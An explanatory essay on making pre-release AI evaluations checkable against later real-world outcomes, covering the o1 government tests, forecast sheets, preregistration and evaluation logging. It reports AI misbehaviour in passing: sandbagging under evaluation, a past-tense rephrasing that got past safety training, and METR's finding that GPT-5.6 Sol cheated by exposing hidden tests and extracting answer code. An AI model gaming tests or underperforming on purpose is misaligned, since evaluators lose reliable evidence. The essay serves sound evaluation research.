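# Designing AI evaluations for decisions so that their results become validation evidence

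## What evaluations made for decisions are, and what would validate them

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Researchers build most evaluations to compare models or track progress, and the timing of the results matters little. Decision-driven evaluations have a deadline because they inform a specific decision, such as whether a company should release a model or a government should restrict one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-initiated review by over 100 experts, that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations for highly consequential release decisions.

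If the model goes into use after the decision, people find out over the following months what it is good for and what goes wrong with it. Evaluators seldom compare their results with that experience, so tests accumulate and it stays unclear how much to trust them.

### A government test of OpenAI's o1

In late 2024, two government bodies, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, tested OpenAI's language model o1 during what they call a limited period of access before its release on December 5. Their joint technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers tests in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development.

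Staff first ran the tests on a "development set" of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was. They fixed the prompts and the software around the model, then ran the full set. Some bugs remained, so they returned to the practice tasks, then ran everything again and wrote up the findings. The repairs mattered because the early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and the institutes had to build workarounds for both.

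For cyberattacks, the US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional hacking contests. In each one, the player has to find a hidden string by breaking into a system or cracking a code. The model got ten attempts at each challenge, with at most 100 messages per attempt. It solved 45% of the challenges at least once, against 35% for the best of the older models that the institutes ran for comparison, a difference of four challenges. The standard error of the 45% score is about eight percentage points by the institutes' own formula, which divides the spread of scores across tasks by the square root of one less than the number of tasks.

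The institutes shared their findings with OpenAI before the release, and the decision to release was OpenAI's. They cautioned readers not to take the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how long each tier of testing takes. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff run tests that need more manual effort, which also take one to two weeks. The deepest tier takes several weeks and includes "red teaming", in which experts attack or probe the model. It can also include studies of whether people do harmful tasks better with the model's help.

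Governments have since taken a larger part in these decisions. The US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, it has run more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five developers. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its public release because of a way to bypass the model's safeguards against cyber misuse. It lifted the restriction on June 30, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. That month it also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials acting this quickly have to use whatever evidence already exists.

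### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Psychologists treat validity as a property of what someone concludes from a test score, so they would ask whether the conclusions drawn from the o1 evaluation are valid, rather than whether the test itself is. They have argued over the word since the 1950s because they, too, measure things nobody can see directly. The subtitle of Samuel Messick's paper on validity, which *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) cites, includes the phrase "validation of inferences".

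From o1's 45% score, one person may conclude that it would solve a little under half of other challenges from similar contests, and another that it would give a criminal little real help in attacking a company's network. The second conclusion needs far more support. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the same distinction in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that a model that answers 60% of a standard question set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but that expecting the same on real tasks is an assumption, because those tasks do not come from the set. They add that a success shows the minimum a model can do, while a failure shows little.

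A validity study gathers evidence for or against such a conclusion. The literature groups this evidence in several overlapping ways, but three kinds are enough here.

Evidence about content is about whether the tasks cover what the conclusion is about or only the part that is easy to test. In the o1 evaluation, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the challenges were.

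Evidence about internal structure comes from the pattern of scores. If ten tasks supposedly measure one skill, models that do well on some should tend to do well on the others, and repeating the test should give a similar result. Checking this takes item-level data, meaning the response and score on every task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) finds little such evidence to support how people interpret AI benchmark scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a test can also return the same score every time while leaving out much of what it is supposed to measure.

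Evidence about outcomes links the score to something outside the test. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) distinguishes two forms by timing. Concurrent validity compares the test with an outcome measured at about the same time. Predictive validity compares it with a later outcome; the paper's example is whether scores on a depression questionnaire predict future depressive episodes. For AI, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the predictive question as whether the score predicts performance in real-world deployment.

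Evaluators rarely supply much of this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, started from 46,114 articles and examined 445 in detail. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), slightly under half of the benchmarks reported no validation, even though a written rationale would have counted.

Decision-driven evaluations of an unreleased model also cannot be checked against outcomes, because the outcomes do not exist yet, and more money or staff would not change that. Other checks are possible before release, but they compare tests only with opinions or with other tests. Experts can judge a test's content while it runs, and the same run produces the scores that show its internal structure. The UK institute can also check within weeks whether its quick automated tests agree with its slower red teaming, which it lists as an open scientific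 question.

Testing older models that already have a history of use is a partial shortcut. The o1 evaluation included models that had been public for months, which the institutes thought could provide a reference point for real-world impact. But this works only if someone has collected the outcomes for those older models, and it assumes that scores will relate to real-world impact for a new model as they did for the old ones. That assumption is shaky, partly because people keep learning to get more out of a model. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The institutes expected something similar with o1, and wrote that users would likely discover techniques that the testers had no time to find.

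### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a system's real-world usefulness or risk. They trace it to three limitations.

The first problem is with the tests. Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. In experiments, models have also performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

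Models can also have problems in use that their benchmark scores don't reflect. In one study that the report describes, models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable versions. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

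Finally, testers cannot think of everything. In one set of experiments, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training.

These findings make a good case that the gap exists, but they are much weaker evidence of its size. Researchers had altered the warm models for their study, so it shows that a benchmark can miss an important difference, but not how often that happens with the models companies release. The medical study does involve real use, but a strong score alongside some unsafe answers is a contradiction only if somebody had said beforehand how many unsafe answers the score implied. The direction of the gap is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues write that tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, and also that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A test that overstated everything by the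 same amount would be easy to correct. Finding out whether a particular test errs in a regular way requires many pairs of results from before release and outcomes from after it, with each pair coming from the same model.

### Closing the loop

Several groups have asked for feedback of this kind. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They draw three lessons from fields with a longer record of safety testing, such as transport, aerospace and drugs. Evaluations should measure things that bear on real-world performance, the measures should be continually refined, and institutions should be built to do the work.

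In car safety, one of their examples of refinement, ideas about the right thing to measure changed over time. The industry first blamed crashes on drivers and responded with driver education and licenses. As accidents continued to rise, attention moved to how well a car protects the people inside it, and in Europe the idea of a safe car later grew to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists.

For AI, Weidinger and colleagues ask evaluators to compare results from before release with monitoring afterward, and to use the comparison to recalibrate the early tests. If monitoring showed that AI-written code works but that users often misunderstand and misapply it, evaluators could add a test of whether people can read the code. Few evaluations could detect such a problem, since by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system. They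 also hold that a science needs theories it can express as testable hypotheses, though they do not work out what a hypothesis would look like for a single release test.

The two institutes reached a similar view from the practical side. Their o1 report states that clearer conclusions would need longer evaluations, more resources, and monitoring of the deployed model under realistic conditions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US institute's parent agency, discussed post-deployment monitoring in a March 2026 report.

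Turning the request into a routine takes six steps, in this order:

1. Forecast. Before the run, the evaluators write down what the result will imply about something observable after release. If they skip this, almost any later event will seem to fit the score.
2. Record. They keep the model version, the tools and settings, the transcripts and the item-level data. When a forecast fails and there is no such record, nobody can tell whether the model, the scoring or the set-up was at fault.
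3. Archive. They store the record where later researchers can find it and get permission to use it, including the parts too dangerous to publish. Otherwise each evaluation stays a single case, and no one can pool it with others.
4. Outcomes. Someone counts what happened in use, along with the exposure, meaning how much people used the model. With this step missing there is nothing to check the forecast against, and a count without exposure cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a popular one.
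5. Comparison. Someone puts forecast and outcome together in a paired record. Until that happens, the two halves can sit in different offices for years while the test's predictive validity remains unknown.
6. Revision. The evaluators change the tasks, or narrow the conclusions they draw from them. If they never do, decision-makers go on receiving results from a test that has already failed.

The routine suits harms common enough to count. A catastrophe that might happen once or never will have no rate to compare with a forecast. Evaluators can at most use outcomes to check the smaller steps that would lead to it, such as whether people who misuse a model get the kind of help that the test measured.

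The o1 evaluation was careful, but it still shows where the chain breaks in practice. The institutes said they were not making a forecast, because assessing the size and probability of the risks would require considering factors that the evaluation did not cover. Their record is unusually detailed, yet the published numbers disagree. In the technical report, o1 solved 46% of the UK institute's challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, the same as the best older model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, an overview of the same tests, lists 36% for o1 and 46% for the older model. Item-level data would show which is right. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings, so outsiders would need access to an archive to check them. The version that the institutes tested also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public one, so any outcomes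 of public use would come from a somewhat different system.

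## Stating the evaluation's claim as a forecast before the run

Suppose evaluators test a model's hacking ability before its release and report that they "could not rule out serious help to attackers". They would be right whether or not a wave of attacks followed, because they never claimed that anything would happen. However carefully they ran the test, nobody can learn whether it was any good by comparing that report with what happened.

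A forecast restates a finding so that it can turn out wrong. Most of the work is specifying what the original sentence left open, such as who the attackers are, what counts as serious help, and how long to wait before concluding that the attackers received none.

### A forecast sheet for a ten-day test

This example and its numbers are hypothetical. A developer plans to release a model on a fixed date. A government institute has ten working days to test it on 50 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Before the run, the institute's staff fill in a sheet with eight entries.

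| Part | Hypothetical entry |
| --- | --- |
| Population of users | Everyone with an account on the developer's own app or programming interface, but not people who reach the model through other companies |
| Outcome | A confirmed misuse case: an account for which two of the developer's investigators, working separately, conclude from the logs that the model wrote working attack code for a system the user had no permission to test |
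| Time window | The 90 days after release, plus 30 days for investigators to finish open cases |
| Unit | Cases per million account-months (one account active during one 30-day period is one account-month) |
| State of safeguards | Refusal training and misuse filter, in the versions listed on the sheet; the count stops if the developer replaces either |
| Rate | A median and an 80% interval for each range of test scores |
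| Scoring rule | The interval score |
| Decision | General release if the median forecast for general release is below 1; otherwise, hacking features for vetted customers only |

This outcome is much narrower than "serious help to attackers" because it leaves out help with things other than code, and attacks that the investigators never notice. That is a real drawback, but the developer can count this outcome.

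The staff do not know the score yet, so they write a forecast for each score the model might get:

| Tasks solved (of 50) | Forecast under general release | Forecast with vetted customers only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–15 | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.8) | not needed |
| 16–30 | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.5) | not needed |
| 31–50 | 1.5 (0.5 to 4) | 0.5 (0.1 to 1.5) |

The staff start from the developer's previous model, which solved 12 of the tasks and then produced 0.3 confirmed cases per million account-months. One earlier model can't show how steeply cases rise with the score, so the staff fill in the other rows by judgment and give wide intervals. The forecast rates still have to differ between rows. If the staff would forecast the same rate whatever the score, they don't believe the test bears on the outcome, and it is better to discover this before spending ten days on the test.

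The last column is needed because the decision changes the outcome. If the model solves 40 tasks, the developer restricts access and nobody sees what general release would have led to. With only the middle column, forecasts could be checked against outcomes only when the scores were reassuring, because every alarming score would trigger a restriction.

The institute runs the test with the misuse filter off, because it wants to know what the model can do, but the forecast is about the model with the filter on. The staff therefore have to estimate how much the filter will block, and they should write that estimate down too. Otherwise, when a forecast fails, they can't tell whether the error came from the test or the estimate.

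Next, they check whether they could tell the rows apart from the outcome. If 20 million accounts are active throughout the 90 days, the exposure is 60 million account-months, and the medians for general release imply 18, 36 and 90 cases, which are easy to distinguish. With an exposure of only one million account-months, the medians imply 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5 cases. If cases arise independently, the chance of seeing none is 74%, 55% and 22%, so a count of zero would do little to distinguish the rows. A small product therefore needs a longer window or a more common outcome.

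The scoring rule decides in advance how to grade the forecast, and a good one punishes vagueness as well as error. For an 80% interval, the interval score is:

score = (upper end − lower end) + 10 × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

Lower scores are better. The factor of 10 is 2 divided by 0.2, the share of outcomes that should fall outside an 80% interval. Suppose the model solves 25 tasks, so the forecast is 0.2 to 1.5. An observed rate of 0.9 falls inside the interval, so the score is the interval's width, 1.3. An observed rate of 2.0 is 0.5 above the interval, so the score is 1.3 + 10 × 0.5 = 6.3. A cautious interval from 0 to 10 would almost always contain the observed rate, but it would score at least 10 every time.

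Some outcomes are yes-or-no events, such as whether any confirmed case leads to a break-in that the victim reports to the police. For these, the staff give a probability, which is usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if there is no such break-in and 0.81 if there is.

In the ten-day schedule, the staff draft the sheet on day 1, try out the test on separate practice tasks on day 2, and fix faults and file the final sheet on day 3. They do the full run on days 4 to 7, read transcripts and check the scoring on days 8 and 9, and report on day 10.

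### Filing the plan before the results exist

A forecast is of little use if its makers can quietly edit it afterward. Many scientific fields guard against this through preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan with their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. Most countries require this for clinical trials. Preregistration also works for forecasts about AI models, as OpenAI showed with GPT-5.4.

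The most detailed protocol for AI evaluations comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*. They worry mainly about selective reporting. Developers have an incentive to publish the benchmarks on which their model does well, and the documents that accompany new models contain very little about why the developers chose those benchmarks or whether they ran others. The protocol has six phases, which the institute in the example could follow like this:

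1. Goals. The staff write down why they are testing (to inform a release decision), what they are testing, and how precise the answer has to be. They also list their resources, deadlines and risks, with a fallback for each risk.
2. Design. They survey the available tests and choose some, with a better reason than popularity. They then specify the analysis.
3. Plan. They circulate a project plan for comment, then file everything so far in a repository that stamps it with the date. They can strip out sensitive details, such as the names of team members.
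4. Data collection. They run pilots, fix what breaks, record the changes, and then run the full test.
5. Analysis. They look over the data, carry out the planned analysis, and check whether its assumptions hold.
6. Review. They draw conclusions, note what went badly, decide on next steps, and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

If the staff considered precision in phase 1, they would find a weakness in the hypothetical sheet. For a model that solves half of 50 tasks, the standard error is about seven percentage points, or three to four tasks. A model that solves 29 could easily have solved 32 of a different 50, but the sheet treats those two scores very differently. The staff could use more tasks, or replace the three ranges with a curve.

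Carro and colleagues describe the two filings, at the end of phases 3 and 6, as the desirable minimum. They also allow private filing, with access for a review board or a trusted outside party, which matters for a test whose tasks could help attackers. The protocol has no step for predicting anything about use after release, and Carro and colleagues say they do not cover in detail how to use results to decide whether to deploy a model. The forecast sheet would fit into phase 2, next to the analysis plan.

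They offer little evidence that the protocol works. They applied it to six cases, including a search for prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods and a choice between two face recognition systems. Five of the six build on existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases are useful as models for filling in the forms, but they can't show whether filing a plan first changes how evaluators behave. None of them tests an unreleased model under a deadline.

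Government guidance is less demanding. NIST released a draft on automated benchmark tests (AI 800-2) on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and fall into three groups: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The draft appears not to have been finalized by July 2026, when a guide that builds on it still linked to the initial public draft.

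That guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It is more explicit about timing. Before they develop or run a test, evaluators need to specify what they are evaluating for and should precisely define the ability they want to measure. They should also consider whether the test is meant to predict a real-world outcome, and document whether each benchmark measures the ability directly, is only related to it, or predicts later outcomes of interest.

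An evaluator who follows this advice must say that a test is supposed to predict something, but need not say what it predicts for the model being tested. The Network's guide also doesn't cover interpreting results, red teaming, or testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools over many steps. A hacking test like the one in the example tests an agent, although the Network notes that many of the guide's practices still apply to such tests.

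Evaluators can prove that a plan existed before the run without publishing the plan itself. They compute a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and publish only the hash before the run. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows how little effort this takes a research team. It includes a table of experiment plans, most of them with a date and the beginning of a hash that the researchers recorded before they had any results. The table also lists a test that found no effect, a claim that the data did not support, and an experiment that the researchers never ran, all of which tend to go unreported when nobody has to account for them.

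For a government test, the evaluators should publish the full hash somewhere they don't control. Some of the printed hashes are only eight characters long, so someone could produce a different file that matches in about four billion tries, which a computer can manage quickly. The hash should be published elsewhere because a date in the evaluators' own files proves nothing to a skeptic.

### A rehearsal that finishes before the deadline

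The outcomes in the example arrive four months after release, but evaluators can get some feedback on their forecasting much sooner by predicting the results of other tests. Chan proposes such "prediction evaluations" in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. A person or team sees the results of one set of tests and predicts how the same model will do on a different set without running those tests, and a judge grades the prediction. Chan argues that people who cannot predict a model's behavior on further tests probably cannot predict its behavior in the real world either.

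His main example is a regulator who licenses high-risk models. A developer submits a model with its test results, and the regulator builds a new set of tests of the same general kind, with more varied inputs. The regulator puts the developer's staff in a monitored setting where they cannot run the new tests, describes those tests in detail, and asks them to predict whether the model will succeed on each one. The regulator then compares the predictions with what the model does. If the staff do little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until their predictions improve.

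The institute could run a small version on itself. It would set aside 20 of its 50 tasks, run the other 30 first, and have the staff predict whether the model will succeed on each of the 20. Coin tosses would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time, so 14 would be weak evidence of skill. Chance is also a poor standard when the tasks are very easy or very hard. If a model solves nine tasks in ten, anyone who always answers "yes" will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan suggests a better comparison, with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute.

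Chan is unsure whether this is worth the trouble. A developer who doubts its results could run more tests without predicting anything first. Perhaps nobody can predict test results well, which would be useful to learn once but would leave little point in grading each developer's predictions. He also leaves open how much forecasters should know about the tests, since a full description makes the job too easy and a vague one may make it impossible.

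People who predict test results well may still be wrong about real use, so a failed prediction is more informative than a successful one. If the institute's staff cannot predict the results on 20 hacking tasks from the results on 30 similar ones, they should widen the intervals on their forecast sheet.

### When the plan changes mid-run

Plans for short tests usually change on the first day of testing. The institutes that tested o1 had to fix their software and start again, and a rule against changes would have left them with a worse test. Carro and colleagues consider departures from a filed plan completely acceptable if the evaluators can explain them clearly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who adjust a test repeatedly to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

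A forecast makes this harder, because a change to the test can also change what the score means. Suppose the model has solved 27 tasks, and on day 5 the staff notice that it ran out of its 100 permitted messages on 12 tasks. They rerun those 12 with a limit of 200 messages, and the model solves six more, raising its score to 33. That score is in the top range, which would lead to restricted access.

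The staff should keep both scores. They wrote the filed forecast for a 100-message limit, so it applies to the 27, and they should not move it to the 33 just because that looks like a fairer test. But the 33 may well be closer to what a patient attacker could get, and the decision-makers need to know about it. So the staff write a second forecast for the higher limit, date it, and file it next to the first. Ideally they also rerun the previous model with 200 messages, because the whole sheet starts from that model's score. If the developer restricts access, the forecasts for general release lapse, and the institute later checks the new forecast for vetted customers.

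The forecast sheet can list in advance some of the changes that would require a new forecast. Restarting a crashed machine would not, but allowing more attempts, dropping tasks or giving the model new tools would. Staff then have less room to argue on day 9 of the run that one of these changes was only a repair.

### Do forecasts cost too much time or reward excessive caution?

Preregistration takes work at the start, but Carro and colleagues argue that evaluators would have to do much of that work later anyway, and that planning can reveal before an expensive run that there are too few data points for the intended analysis. They also mention that UK AISI uses preregistration to speed up its work. But they warn that their protocol is "not well suited" to evaluations with very short timelines, and say that it is most valuable where results serve as evidence for high-stakes decisions. Evaluations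 made for a release decision usually have both very short timelines and high stakes.

The forecast sheet is a reasonable compromise. In the example it takes most of one day out of ten, but the staff could write much of it before they see the model. The population, outcome, window, unit and scoring rule can stay the same from one model to the next, and so can the analysis plan if the institute reuses its tests. Staff need to reconsider only the rates and the state of the safeguards for each model.

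Another objection is about incentives. Chan notes that underestimating a dangerous ability may harm society more than overestimating it, so a regulator may want to punish underestimates more heavily. Forecasters would then learn to exaggerate the danger. He suggests that the regulator could grade the reasoning behind a forecast as well as the number, or penalize people who consistently overestimate across several forecasts.

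The Brier score, where lower is better, gives evaluators some reason not to overstate a risk to be safe. Suppose an evaluator believes that the chance of a reported break-in is 10% but writes 40%. She should expect a score of 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.18. If she had written 10%, she would expect 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The expected extra penalty for writing a number other than the one you believe is the square of the difference between them. Caution belongs in the entry for the decision, where officials need her honest estimate so that they can choose to restrict a model at a 10% risk if the harm would be bad enough.

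A forecast's score only matters to people who expect someone to look at it, and a single forecast can't reveal exaggeration. If an evaluator gives an event a 40% chance and it doesn't happen, that is unremarkable. If she forecasts 40% for each of twenty separate events and only two occur, luck is an unlikely explanation, because accurate forecasts would produce two or fewer less than 1% of the time. An institute that makes two such forecasts a year would need ten years to reach twenty, which is a good reason to put several outcomes on every forecast sheet.

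## Recording the run so that others can reanalyze it

In the ten-day example, the outcome is known four months after release. By then the institute's staff are busy with other models, and the developer may have withdrawn the version they tested. If the forecast turns out wrong, an overall score of 27 out of 50 won't help anyone find out why.

### One set of runs, three results

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had to decide how to score OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when the model kept cheating. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same basic agent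 software. On one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If the same attempts count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. If METR leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then have no data. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

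METR could calculate all three from the same runs because it had a result for every attempt and had identified the attempts that involved cheating. Someone who had kept only the figure of 11.3 hours could not rescore the runs, even if that way of scoring was wrong for their forecast. For a forecast about useful work, cheating should count as failure, since an employer gains little from software that only appears to pass its tests. For a forecast about break-ins, the right way to score cheating is less clear, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is close to the skill being forecast.

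METR also corrected a mistake of its own in March 2026. Its suite has about 230 tasks, and each model attempts most of them about eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

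Until March 3, METR's program fit h and β to the results with a penalty that grew with the square of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. This mattered most for the strongest models, which succeed at most of the tasks. No task takes a person more than 30 hours, so few results show where these models' success falls to 50%, and a flatter curve reaches 50% later. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting this problem lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

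The same post tries other reasonable ways to analyze the saved results, mostly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest time horizon:

- When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the model's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A task-by-task comparison with the previous Opus traced almost all of the difference to a few AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter.
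- When METR pretended that the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Giving a model extra credit lowers its score here because the curve no longer has to stay flat to accommodate a few failures on easy tasks.
- When METR treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%.

Outsiders can reanalyze results too. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, uses the data to point out that only 14 tasks fall between one and four hours, the range the best models had reached in 2025.

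### What to save, and who has to save it

Testing software automatically saves much of what a later analyst needs. People have to save the rest themselves, and a hurried team is likely to skip it.

| Item | What goes wrong later without it | Who saves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact model version | The outcomes may come from a different version with the same name | Software saves the name; staff ask the developer for the version |
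| Safeguards on or off | Nobody can separate an error in the test from an error in the estimate of what the safeguards block | Staff |
| Tasks and prompts, as the model received them | A rerun may use different tasks without anyone noticing | Software |
| Tools and test environment | A broken tool looks like a weak model | Software saves the tool calls; staff save a copy of the environment |
| Budgets for messages, tokens or time | A low score may only reflect a low limit | Software, for limits set in the software |
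| Every attempt | A task solved once in five tries looks the same as one solved every time | Software |
| Transcripts | Cheating, refusals and crashes look like ordinary successes and failures | Software |
| Item-level scores | Nobody can remove a bad task or link the test to its replacement | Software |
| Version of the grader (the program, model or person that marks answers) | A change in grading looks like a change in the model | Software saves the settings; staff check the version |
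| Human judgments | Nobody knows which scores people changed, or why | Staff |

Some of these failures have happened. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared the scores, answer by answer, with the official records. On one benchmark, the rerun and the official run had no examples in common. Both followed the same recipe, but the data preparation software had ordered the rows differently and so picked different examples. On another, the official record contained empty answers from the model Pythia, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers that scored low but above zero. An analyst with only the official average would have concluded that Pythia could not do the task at all.

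The least that a ten-day test should leave behind is:

1. The complete log of every run, including runs that the staff later discarded. In the example, that is 250 transcripts for the main run.
2. A note with the model's exact version, the dates of testing, and the name and version of each safeguard, marked on or off.
3. A copy of the tasks, the test environment and the grader, rather than a link to where they were that week.
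4. A list of every decision that changed a score, with the old score, the new score, the person and the reason.

Only the second and fourth need much writing, and both are easier to write during the test than four months later. The staff should also store the forecast sheet with the log, since each is of little use without the other.

### An Inspect log, field by field

Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the UK AI Safety Institute), writes a log file for each test run. The log contains the fields below, which UK AISI's *Log Files* documents.

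| Field | Contents | Use in a later analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `version` | Version of the log format | Shows how to read the file |
| `status` | Whether the run started, succeeded or ended in an error | Keeps half-finished runs out of the results |
| `eval` | The task, the model and the time of creation | Identifies what the staff tested, and when |
| `plan` | The "solvers" (the steps that take the model through a task) and the model's generation settings | Shows whether two runs were alike |
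| `results` | Overall scores | Gives the number in the official report |
| `stats` | Tokens that the model read and wrote | Shows how much work the score took |
| `error` | Details of a failure that ended the run | Helps separate software faults from the model's failures |
| `tags` and `metadata` | Labels and notes | Gives staff a place for facts that the software can't know |
| `log_updates` | Later changes to tags and metadata, with author and reason | Shows who added what after the run |
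| `samples` | Each task's input, the model's output, the target answer and the score, along with the events of the run | Makes rescoring possible |
| `reductions` | Scores after Inspect combines repeated attempts | Shows how five attempts became one score |

An analysis like METR's depends on the `samples` field. None of these fields is specifically for safeguards, so the institute's staff would have to write "misuse filter off" into `metadata` themselves.

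Inspect's default settings suit a team in a hurry, except that they keep the raw traffic between the testing software and the model only for the first few calls to each model and any calls that fail. This saves space and is enough to check that requests have the right form. If the team suspects that something between it and the model is changing the answers, it can set an option to save every call. In most cases Inspect also saves the provider's ID numbers for requests and responses, so the team can at least ask the provider about a particular call.

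Staff can also correct scores without losing the originals. If a reviewer decides that an attempt was cheating, Inspect's editing function can store the new score with the reviewer's name and reason, keep the old score, and recalculate the overall result. Using this function for every such decision would produce most of the fourth item in the minimum set. But a person with access to the log file can also change it in ways that leave no history. Staff can guard against this by publishing a hash of the log on the day the run ends, as they did with the plan.

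Another command exports a run's settings to a file that Inspect can use to repeat the run, as long as the model is still available. Repeating or rescoring a run from its log can execute code named in the log, so UK AISI advises doing so only with logs from people you trust. Reading a log does not carry this risk.

### A common format for results

Inspect logs are convenient for people who use Inspect, but an analyst combining tests from several institutes will also have to work with logs from other software, tables in papers, and leaderboards that give a single number per model. That number can be badly misleading. Batzner and colleagues mention that LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, because the testing software differed.

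*Every Eval Ever* is their attempt at a shared schema. Each record describes one run in up to five blocks:

1. The source: who ran the test, whether they also developed the model, and whether the numbers come from a run or from a publication.
2. The model, and how the evaluators accessed it. The same model can give different answers through different providers.
3. The settings, such as temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's answers). If nobody knows a setting, the record states this instead of assuming a usual value.
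4. The results, including whether a higher score is better. A score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language and poor on a coding test.
5. Optionally, the individual answers and scores, with full tool use for agents.

Converters automatically turn the logs of three common testing programs, including Inspect, into this format. Contributors have also written converters for leaderboards. An institute that already uses Inspect would therefore need to do little extra work beyond deciding who may read the converted logs.

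Each run also gets its own identification number, even if another run appears to have the same settings, so both LLaMA scores stay in the collection. Contributors cannot overwrite accepted records and must file a correction instead. That would suit paired records, because an institute could attach an outcome to a run's number months later and know that the run had not changed. The schema has no block for forecasts or outcomes, though, so somebody would have to add one.

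In May 2026 the collection held over 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 reporting formats. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* gives a later total of about 229,000. Batzner and colleagues estimate that just rerunning these tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

But many of the records are incomplete. Although they all name the model, on average only 27% of rows give the platform that ran it and 23% give the temperature, with each of the 31 formats weighted equally. Across all rows, the platform is missing or unknown in 98%, because some of the largest sources leave it out. A schema can show that something is missing but can't restore it, and Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always find out why a rerun disagreed with the official record.

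### How much evaluators leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website built on this collection for people who have to use the results. The site combines the run records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. For each result, it shows whether there is enough information to rerun the test, how well the benchmark's documentation covers what a reader needs, who reported the score, and whether scores from different setups or sources disagree. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary for policymakers.

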